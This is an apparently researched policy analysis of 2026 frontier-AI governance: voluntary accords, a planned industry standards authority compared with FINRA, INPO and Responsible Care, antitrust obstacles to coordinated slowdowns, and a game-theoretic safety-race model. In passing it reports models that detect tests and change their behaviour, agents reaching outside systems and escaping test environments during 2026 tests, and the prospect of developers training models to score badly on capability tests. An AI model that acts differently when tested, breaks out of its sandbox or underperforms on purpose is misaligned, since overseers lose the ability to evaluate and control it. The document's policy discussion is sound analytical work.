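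The strongest practical argument for the accord is that Congress had no alternative ready. Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. The Senate had failed to pass mandatory review of frontier models on the day of the lunch. An accord that gets six auditors hired by New Year is better than a bill that never passes, as long as Congress doesn't use it as a reason not to pass one.

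### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more voluntary texts followed within ten weeks. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's November 2026 article "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The testing clause is looser than the accord's commitment to an auditor. The alerts are a useful addition, because a warning from one developer in July could have led others to check their own test environments sooner.

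The Dumfries House Principles, which companies signed in early December, are broader still. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted the text. The ten principles include protecting the environment, respecting human dignity and keeping people in control of AI systems. Developers are supposed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Like the 2015 open letter, they set out aims that would be hard for an outsider to check.

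Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, the Dumfries House Principles and Trump's accord. Microsoft signed all but the accord, and Google signed all but the Paris Call. Meta and the governments of the United States and China also did not sign the Paris Call. Developers can thus choose the promises that suit them, and the only document with dates covers just six companies.

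## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor and sets its own internal standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a shared body that would set standards for testing frontier models and certify the auditors. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA gets much of its power from federal law, but the AI companies now plan to start theirs without any government role.

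### Who could block a release

In June and July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed how governments should deal with frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three wanted American leadership and outside testing before release, but disagreed about who should have the final say.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for the strictest arrangement. He had previously favoured laws that required only transparency, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. By June he thought the risks were clear enough to justify a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The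 government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, a concern that became more concrete when Anthropic's own models were withdrawn soon afterwards.

OpenAI published two proposals. The first, a June blueprint for a federal law, would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government's testing centre, before release. CAISI could not stop a release under this plan, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology. A developer could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection. The main deterrent would be legal liability for severe harm, which the blueprint mentions only as a principle.

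SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes Altman's July proposal in the Financial Times for a US-led international forum that would set standards and share AI technology with the countries and companies that followed those standards. Altman compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can see what an enrichment plant is doing by visiting it, but outsiders can learn little about a model by looking at the data centre where a company trains it.

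On July 14, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The body would classify models as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a set of benchmarks and exempt those that scored lower. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

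| Plan | Who would test | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | The federal government, from the start |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nobody |
| Altman, July | Not settled; the forum's experts would analyse capabilities and risks | Nobody directly, but rule-breakers could lose access to the technology |
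| Hassabis, July | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |

Developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen, so Hassabis wanted the body to update its tests about every quarter and eventually to write secret ones without the companies' help. Under his plan, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

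The plan was popular with people who rarely agree. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and David Sacks, who generally opposes anything like a licence, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Much of this support probably came from the voluntary first stage, which let a company endorse the plan without accepting a veto over its next model. Yoshua Bengio objected to that stage, though he understood the practical case for it, and wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Hassabis gave no date for the change and did not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough.

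### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 and had discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026). A federal version seemed possible for a while. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop one, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee, as it oversees FINRA.

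The federal version stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company would work with other laboratories on standards "with or without government support", and that such standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. By then Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and AP described him as its chair.

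*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information later that month, reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the tentative name and three functions. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained what it could do to a member that ignored the standards.

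They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had considered several well-known people for chief executive but, as far as is publicly known, had not appointed one or opened the authority by early December.

Some competitors dislike the idea. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against it. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg's draft became the White House accord, so the industry now has two overlapping projects. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both, but the accord's other three signatories are not among the authority's reported founders.

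Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in making this objection. But the authority's founders could write rules that suit their own methods, and a smaller company would then have to pay for tests designed around its competitors' models. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would help a smaller company only until it caught up.

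### What gives FINRA its force

FINRA is powerful mainly because federal law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or bar them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers false or misleading information, and also ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

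The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA itself, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not lawfully expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation would then be using government power without government supervision. An AI authority that wanted to shut a company out of the market would face the same objection.

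FINRA's record is mixed even with these powers. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasionally than to comply. Whistleblowers have accused it of going easy on brokers at the biggest firms. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but it did not use the label in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. The companies that FINRA oversees also fund it, which may make it reluctant to offend them. Hassabis proposed funding the AI standards authority the same way.

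FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, so outsiders can check who has broken the rules and what happened next. Much of the research critical of the brokerage industry relies on these records. Nobody has proposed an equivalent public record of AI developers' violations.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association created the Responsible Care programme. Members had to adopt codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety. During the 1990s the association relied on members to report their own progress, and it had no explicit penalties for those that did little.

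Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in the Academy of Management Journal in 2000. Their data covered about 3,600 chemical plants, owned by roughly 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, added up each plant's releases, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. They then combined the results for each company.

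Pollution fell across the industry during those years, but Responsible Care members improved more slowly than companies that had not joined. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme without sanctions attracts opportunists, who can benefit from its good reputation while other members do the work.

Companies chose whether to join, so the study cannot show exactly what members would have done without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this and found an even worse effect on pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001.

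In a separate study of the same period, the same two researchers found the opposite for accidents and estimated that Responsible Care cut their likelihood by about 69%. This may be because an explosion is expensive for the company, while steady pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If so, an AI authority might be better at preventing embarrassing escapes from test environments than at persuading a company to give up a profitable model that endangers other people. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory, which suggests that it also saw the limits of self-reporting.

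### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation have a better example in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches and interviews workers, then grades the plant on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know it.

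The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Utilities would find it hard to run a reactor without this insurance.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that the companies put up with such intrusive inspections because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Leading AI developers are in a similar position. In the summer of 2026, a few companies' break-ins led to calls for rules on the whole industry. But most nuclear utilities in INPO's early years had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing their best methods. An AI developer that shares its best methods may help a rival overtake it.

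American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, which means they had far fewer unplanned shutdowns and long repairs. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

Rees's own account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO sent the utility a damning assessment of its senior managers, and the utility's top executives left.

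INPO has failed in other ways too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspections nor the NRC's had caught it. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them from the public. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak frankly to inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from seeing its grade.

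### Which of these conditions the AI authority has

The table compares the three organisations with the AI authority as press reports describe it.

| Condition | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to join | Federal law | Insurance, and the participation of every operator | Membership of the trade association | None reported |
| Who checks | FINRA's own inspectors | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Mostly the members themselves | Outside auditors that the authority certifies |
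| Cost of doing badly | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Higher premiums, and disapproval from other executives | No explicit penalty | Not settled |
| Federal agency behind it | SEC | NRC | None for the programme, though general pollution law applied | None |

The plan would check compliance better than Responsible Care did in the 1990s, because companies would find it harder to mislead certified auditors than to misreport on their own questionnaires. Otherwise, it currently looks more like Responsible Care than like either of the stronger bodies. It also has an advantage the chemical programme lacked, because a handful of companies build the most capable models and each would quickly notice if another cheated, or at least if it left.

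The founders could add some of the missing conditions without Congress. They could sign contracts that made a member pay a penalty for skipping a required test. Large customers and insurers could refuse to deal with developers that the authority had not approved, much as the nuclear insurer does. Neither step would bind a developer that stayed outside the authority and sold to less careful customers. It would take a law to make membership compulsory or to create a federal supervisor with power over companies that refused to join.

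### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers also agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer could pass one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's November 2026 article "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get".

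The proposal resembles the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, but every developer would stop at the same point. That would answer Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. The proposal would work only if everyone measured capability the same way.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

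perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The measure takes little computation, and scores improve fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power, so a company can estimate a model's score before training it. Unlike an exam with a maximum mark, which stops being useful once every model gets close to it, the measure remains useful after models overtake people, who are already much worse than machines at guessing the next token.

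Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who led influential research in 2020 on how predictably perplexity improves, replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

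The first and third objections are closely connected. A model learns to predict text mainly in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning later trains it to solve problems and carry out long tasks, which can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable by spending more on reinforcement learning. This could make matters worse, since reinforcement learning was the work OpenAI paused in August.

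Developers could also game the score fairly easily. It depends on which text the testers choose and how each company divides text into tokens. Using a fixed passage and scoring per character would solve the token problem, but a developer could still train a model to predict the test passages badly without making it worse at anything else. Developers can game ordinary benchmarks too, but they usually do so to raise their scores, and this test would give them a reason to do poorly.

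Kaplan's objections rule out perplexity as the only measure, but they do not rule out shared limits. Developers could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, research and long tasks, and with the total computing power used in training. Someone independent would have to run those tests, and the planned authority would be an obvious candidate.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law is a serious obstacle to any such agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

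Courts would normally judge an agreement to share safety research or use a common test under antitrust law's rule of reason, and it would have a good chance of being upheld. An agreement to delay better products is much riskier, because customers would get less than they would under competition. A safety motive might not make it legal. An engineers' society once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and left such judgments to Congress.

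Even the fear of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released, and Lawfare suggests that worry about regulators may have been the reason. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix any problems before release.

Four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers point out that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

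Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint includes both remarks. They are awkward for the companies, but the plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and three executives' praise for a fourth does not necessarily mean they promised him anything. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, which does not suggest an effective pact to hold back.

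People have proposed several remedies:

- Official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. They began considering new ones in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include "safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge.
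- A narrow exemption. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let AI laboratories share information about threats.
- A broad exemption. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
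- No exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and suggest a different structure for safety talks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was already good enough.

Guidance would be the quickest of these, but it would only restrain the agencies that issued it. Consumers could still sue, as the four subscribers did, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages. Only a statute could reliably prevent such suits. The narrow exemption seems easy to justify, since a warning about a dangerous jailbreak or a flawed test environment does little to reduce competition. A broad one would let the largest developers decide together how fast the technology improves, with no public body to judge whether they were delaying it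 for safety or for their own benefit.

Federal supervision would also have helped with antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions without breaking antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. An AI authority under a federal agency might have had a similar defence if Congress had given the agency clear powers over the authority. Without a supervisor, the authority will have to keep its rules open to competitors such as Cohere and avoid telling members when to release their models. It could then set tests fairly safely, but coordinating the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind would be a large legal risk.

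The companies can still ask the government for a compulsory slowdown. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. A slowdown required by statute would also not depend on a private agreement among rivals.

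## The arguments for self-governance and for regulation

Few people in this debate want either pure self-regulation or a government that decides every detail. Walker (2026), writing for Google, calls the choice between over-regulation and no regulation a false one, and proposes a standards body that the industry backs and the federal government oversees. The main disagreements are over how much companies should decide for themselves and whether anyone should be able to overrule them.

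### The case for self-governance

The industry's best argument for writing its own rules is that developers know things about their models that an inspector does not. Even some critics accept this premise. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants a federal agency to supervise the industry but agrees that outsiders lack important information. Developers keep their training data, methods and test results secret, and their staff have important know-how that they have never written down. Rules on government pay and hiring also make it hard for an agency to employ people who could interpret this information.

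Companies choose much of this secrecy, though, so a legislature can reduce it by requiring disclosure. Developers' expertise is also a better reason to consult them than to let them judge themselves. Thomas proposes lending laboratory staff to the committees that write technical rules, while a federal agency makes the final decisions. Developers also understand their own models less well than the argument assumes. Rost points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behavior, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. In the summer of 2026, developers with this access still failed to stop their agents from reaching outside systems during tests.

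Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. Thomas calls this the pacing problem and says that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". By February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 AI bills, and state legislators about 1,200. Demis Hassabis, who proposed the industry standards body, likewise wanted testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht).

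Wheeler still thinks lawmakers should not wait, because without rules companies act in their own interest. Legislators can leave the technical details to a body that revises them quickly, much as the EU left them to its code of practice. FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, changes its rules in two ways. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the public then has 60 days to comment while the Securities and Exchange Commission can still reverse it. A major change needs approval first, which often takes a few months. Thomas would give an AI body the same two procedures, so that it could replace an outdated test immediately. Voluntary rules also go out of date, as OpenAI found with its safety framework.

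A rule can also be wrong from the start. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) cites the Collingridge dilemma: the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people have widely adopted it, and by then it is hard to control. A legislature that acts early might ban a harmless method or require a useless test. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* therefore treats voluntary practice as a trial. If companies show that a measure works, lawmakers have some evidence that it will not backfire when they make it compulsory. California followed roughly this path when it turned developers' safety frameworks into a legal duty.

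But the Collingridge dilemma is also an argument against waiting, since it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Thomas notes that some of the harms developers themselves warn about would be irreversible, and that no court could compensate the victims. A trial is useful only if somebody measures the results and decides what to do next. The White House set up no such process for its 2023 commitments, and outside academics had to work out how far companies had kept them. The risk of choosing the wrong rule is a good reason to begin with rules that are easy to correct. A mistaken reporting requirement wastes staff time until a legislature repeals it, whereas a mistaken ban could delay a useful medicine.

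The last argument for self-governance is that if one country imposes strict rules, developers may move elsewhere or foreign rivals may overtake them. The strict country would then lose both the industry and its power to regulate it, and the same dangerous model would appear anyway under weaker rules. The second Trump administration has relied on a version of this argument. According to the Hoover Institution, the administration replaced Biden's approach with a "light touch" policy that put innovation and American competitiveness first. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) discusses the same worry.

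However, a law can apply wherever a company sells its model, as the EU's AI Act does, so moving the laboratory does not help a developer that still wants European customers. This does not address a foreign developer that never enters the market, or one that publishes its weights for anyone to copy. But voluntary restraint has the same weakness, because an American company that pauses under its own safety policy gives a Chinese rival as much time to catch up as one that pauses because of a law. The argument therefore supports international rules better than it supports self-governance. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, ask Congress to act quickly but want rules that are "international in scope". An essay from OMFIF (2023), a think tank on finance and central banking, described a worldwide limit on computing power as the most robust way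 to prevent dangerous development. Both the United States and China would have to agree to such a limit, and neither signed even the September 2026 declaration in favour of compulsory testing.

### The case for regulation

Supporters of regulation usually begin with competition, which Thomas says can punish a careful company. If a company spends more time on safety, it releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors whose money it needs for the next model's computing power. Thomas gives Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause and OpenAI's shorter testing periods as examples. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* makes the broader claim that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge. If a law requires every developer to do the same tests, none of them falls behind its competitors by testing.

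But careful companies do not always fall behind. OpenAI remained among the leaders despite its short pause in August 2026. Safety can also attract customers. In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The Tech Policy Press article cites this survey and argues that independent evaluation would give people who are wary more confidence. Thomas's claim that competition left Anthropic "no choice" is therefore too strong. However, customers can reward only the precautions they can see. They can tell whether a chatbot gives good answers, but not whether its developer has properly guarded the weights or tested it for the ability to help someone make biological weapons.

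There is also a democratic argument for regulation. A developer's staff and investors accept some risk in return for a possible reward, but a patient whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to any. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, writes that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether the companies or democratic institutions will write the rules. Rost's test is whether the people affected have a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions, which they usually lack under a company's own policy.

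Some people would rather let victims sue than have officials approve models in advance. This could work for small and medium-sized harms. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so it has little financial reason to care about losses beyond that amount. Insurance only partly solves this. According to Thomas, private insurers of American nuclear plants jointly provide policies of only $500 million, while a single commercial aircraft carries insurance of $750 million to $2 billion. The government has to cover nuclear losses above the private limit.

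Defenders of self-governance can answer that delay also harms the public, for example when a treatment arrives a year later than it might have. That harm is real, but the public should be able to weigh it for itself. According to a figure Thomas cites, 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. A more difficult objection is that governments do not always act openly. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted models under standards it kept secret, which gave the public little more say than a company's policy would have. People in other countries face many of the same risks but cannot vote in American elections.

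Another weakness of self-written rules is that the company that wrote them can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Governments also withdraw rules, as President Trump did with Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and a company with stable leadership could in principle keep a promise for longer than that order lasted. But an executive order is the kind of government rule most like a company policy, because one person can cancel it. Repealing a statute requires a vote, usually after a public debate in which opponents can try to save it. The EU had to pass an amending law even to postpone parts of the AI Act.

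Finally, a voluntary agreement does not apply to companies that stay out of it, and the companies most willing to join may be the ones that need it least. In April 2026 Thomas noted that every major frontier laboratory except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

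Few companies build frontier models, so voluntary commitments can still cover most of the market with only a handful of signatories. Large customers could also choose to deal only with companies that sign. These arguments have some force, but one careless company can undo much of the benefit, because several safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards in response to a rival. Laws also have gaps. An American statute may not reach a Chinese laboratory, and Congress has not passed a general statute. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that in this situation the states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

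### Capture by the industry

Opponents of regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve the industry instead of the public. Officials depend on companies for technical advice and may hope to work for them later, and companies can afford to lobby for years over a single clause. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models after pressure from the technology industry. Large companies may also want rules that keep competitors out. In a 2021 paper on voluntary commitments, Han, Lenaerts and two colleagues note that strict regulation is harder on start-ups and can leave a few big companies in control of a market.

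Self-regulation does not avoid the problem, because the industry controls the rules from the beginning. A Brookings essay calls Hassabis's proposal for a standards body "obviously self-serving", but also argues that governments could use such standards to protect wider public interests. Google, Amazon and Meta are themselves general donors to Brookings, as it discloses directly below an article in which Wheeler attacks the concentration of power in AI. The donations evidently did not stop him from criticising the industry, but they show how hard it is to find an institution with no connection to it.

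Thomas accepts that companies could capture his proposed body, but argues that they already influence AI policy through private lobbying. Under his plan, each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and the public could comment on proposed rules. Financial regulation offers some evidence that such bodies can improve. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The Securities and Exchange Commission responded by requiring more varied governing boards, with seats for the public. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

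Both reforms came after investors had lost money, which makes them a less reassuring precedent for AI, where a first failure could be catastrophic. An AI body would also have perhaps a dozen members, several of them among the richest companies in the world, while FINRA has more than 3,000. A dozen companies are easier to watch, as Thomas points out, but each would have far more power over its regulator than an ordinary stockbroker has over FINRA. Thomas argues more persuasively that the cost of safety tests is unlikely to keep out start-ups, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That argument would fail if the rules also covered much smaller models.

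The risk of capture therefore doesn't settle whether companies or governments should write the rules. Under either system, it matters more whether outsiders can see how companies influence the rules and whether someone with no stake in the industry can reverse a bad decision.

### A race between two developers

Researchers have used game theory to study the claim that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) builds on the race model from a 2019 paper by Han and others. The Future of Life Institute helped fund both papers.

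Two developers race for a prize, B, such as control of a new market. Each must complete W steps of work, and they split the prize if they finish together. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips precautions and works s times as fast, but has probability p of losing everything in a disaster. This version leaves out the full model's terms for the developers' income in each round and the cost of precautions, which hardly matter in a short race for a very large prize.

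The model measures success by the average gain per round. Two safe developers need W rounds and split the prize, so each gains B/2W per round. Unsafe developers finish in W/s rounds, so the same prize is worth s times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. If one developer is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one finishes first and the safe one gets nothing. In units of B/W, a developer's expected gains are:

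| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

The first threshold shows when the two developers would both be better off if both were safe. That requires the gain in the top left of the table to exceed the gain in the bottom right:

1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which gives p > 1 − 1/s

The second threshold shows when safe conduct will spread. The researchers simulate a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who do better. In a large population, the conduct more likely to take over is the one that does better when half of the developers are safe and half are unsafe. A developer then meets each kind of rival equally often, so the comparison is between the sums of the two rows:

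1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which gives p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, both developers gain from taking the risk. Above 0.78, safe conduct spreads without outside pressure. Between the two, unsafe conduct spreads even though both developers would gain from safety.

For example, suppose the risk is 0.6 and B/W is 100. Two safe developers gain 50 each, and two unsafe ones gain only 30 each. But a developer facing a safe rival can raise its gain from 50 to 60 by skipping precautions. If its rival is unsafe, it gets 30 by also being unsafe and nothing by staying safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 instead of 50.

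The incentives change if the risk is 0.7. If its rival is safe, a developer now gains 50 by staying safe and only 45 by skipping precautions, so it would choose to be safe if it could trust the rival. If the rival skips precautions, the developer gets 22.5 by skipping them too and nothing by staying safe. This is an assurance game, in which developers skip precautions because they fear their rival will, so a reliable way to check the rival's conduct could be enough to solve the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer will skip precautions even if it trusts its rival, so verification has to come with a penalty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites other work that treats the AI race as an assurance game or "trust dilemma", at least under some conditions.

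More competitors make the problem worse, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that skips precautions and wins. Han and colleagues calculated in 2019 that with five developers the first threshold stays at 0.33 but the second rises from 0.78 to 0.94.

### Punishing all risk-taking or only broken pledges

Nobody can measure the risk, p, of a technology that does not yet exist, so a regulator cannot limit punishment to unsafe conduct in the middle range of risk. Han and colleagues therefore compared two policies that do not require the regulator to know p. Under the first, the regulator punishes every developer that skips precautions. Under the second, developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and the regulator punishes only those that break the pledge. A pledge takes effect only if both developers in a race agree to it.

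The researchers gave developers five possible strategies. Some developers stay out of the agreement and either act safely anyway or openly take risks. Others pledge and keep their word, pledge and cheat, or pledge, keep their word and punish a partner who cheats. In the main version, honest developers who want an agreement take risks if the other side refuses to make one. A variant in which these developers always act safely gave similar levels of safety.

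In one set of simulations, punishment reduced the cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. After the first round, a cheat who had been moving at 1.5 would slow to 0.5, behind a punisher moving at 0.7. In a second set, both lost 1, so the punisher stopped completely while the cheat still moved at 0.5. The researchers also tested punishment by an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, which isn't in the race and so has no speed to lose.

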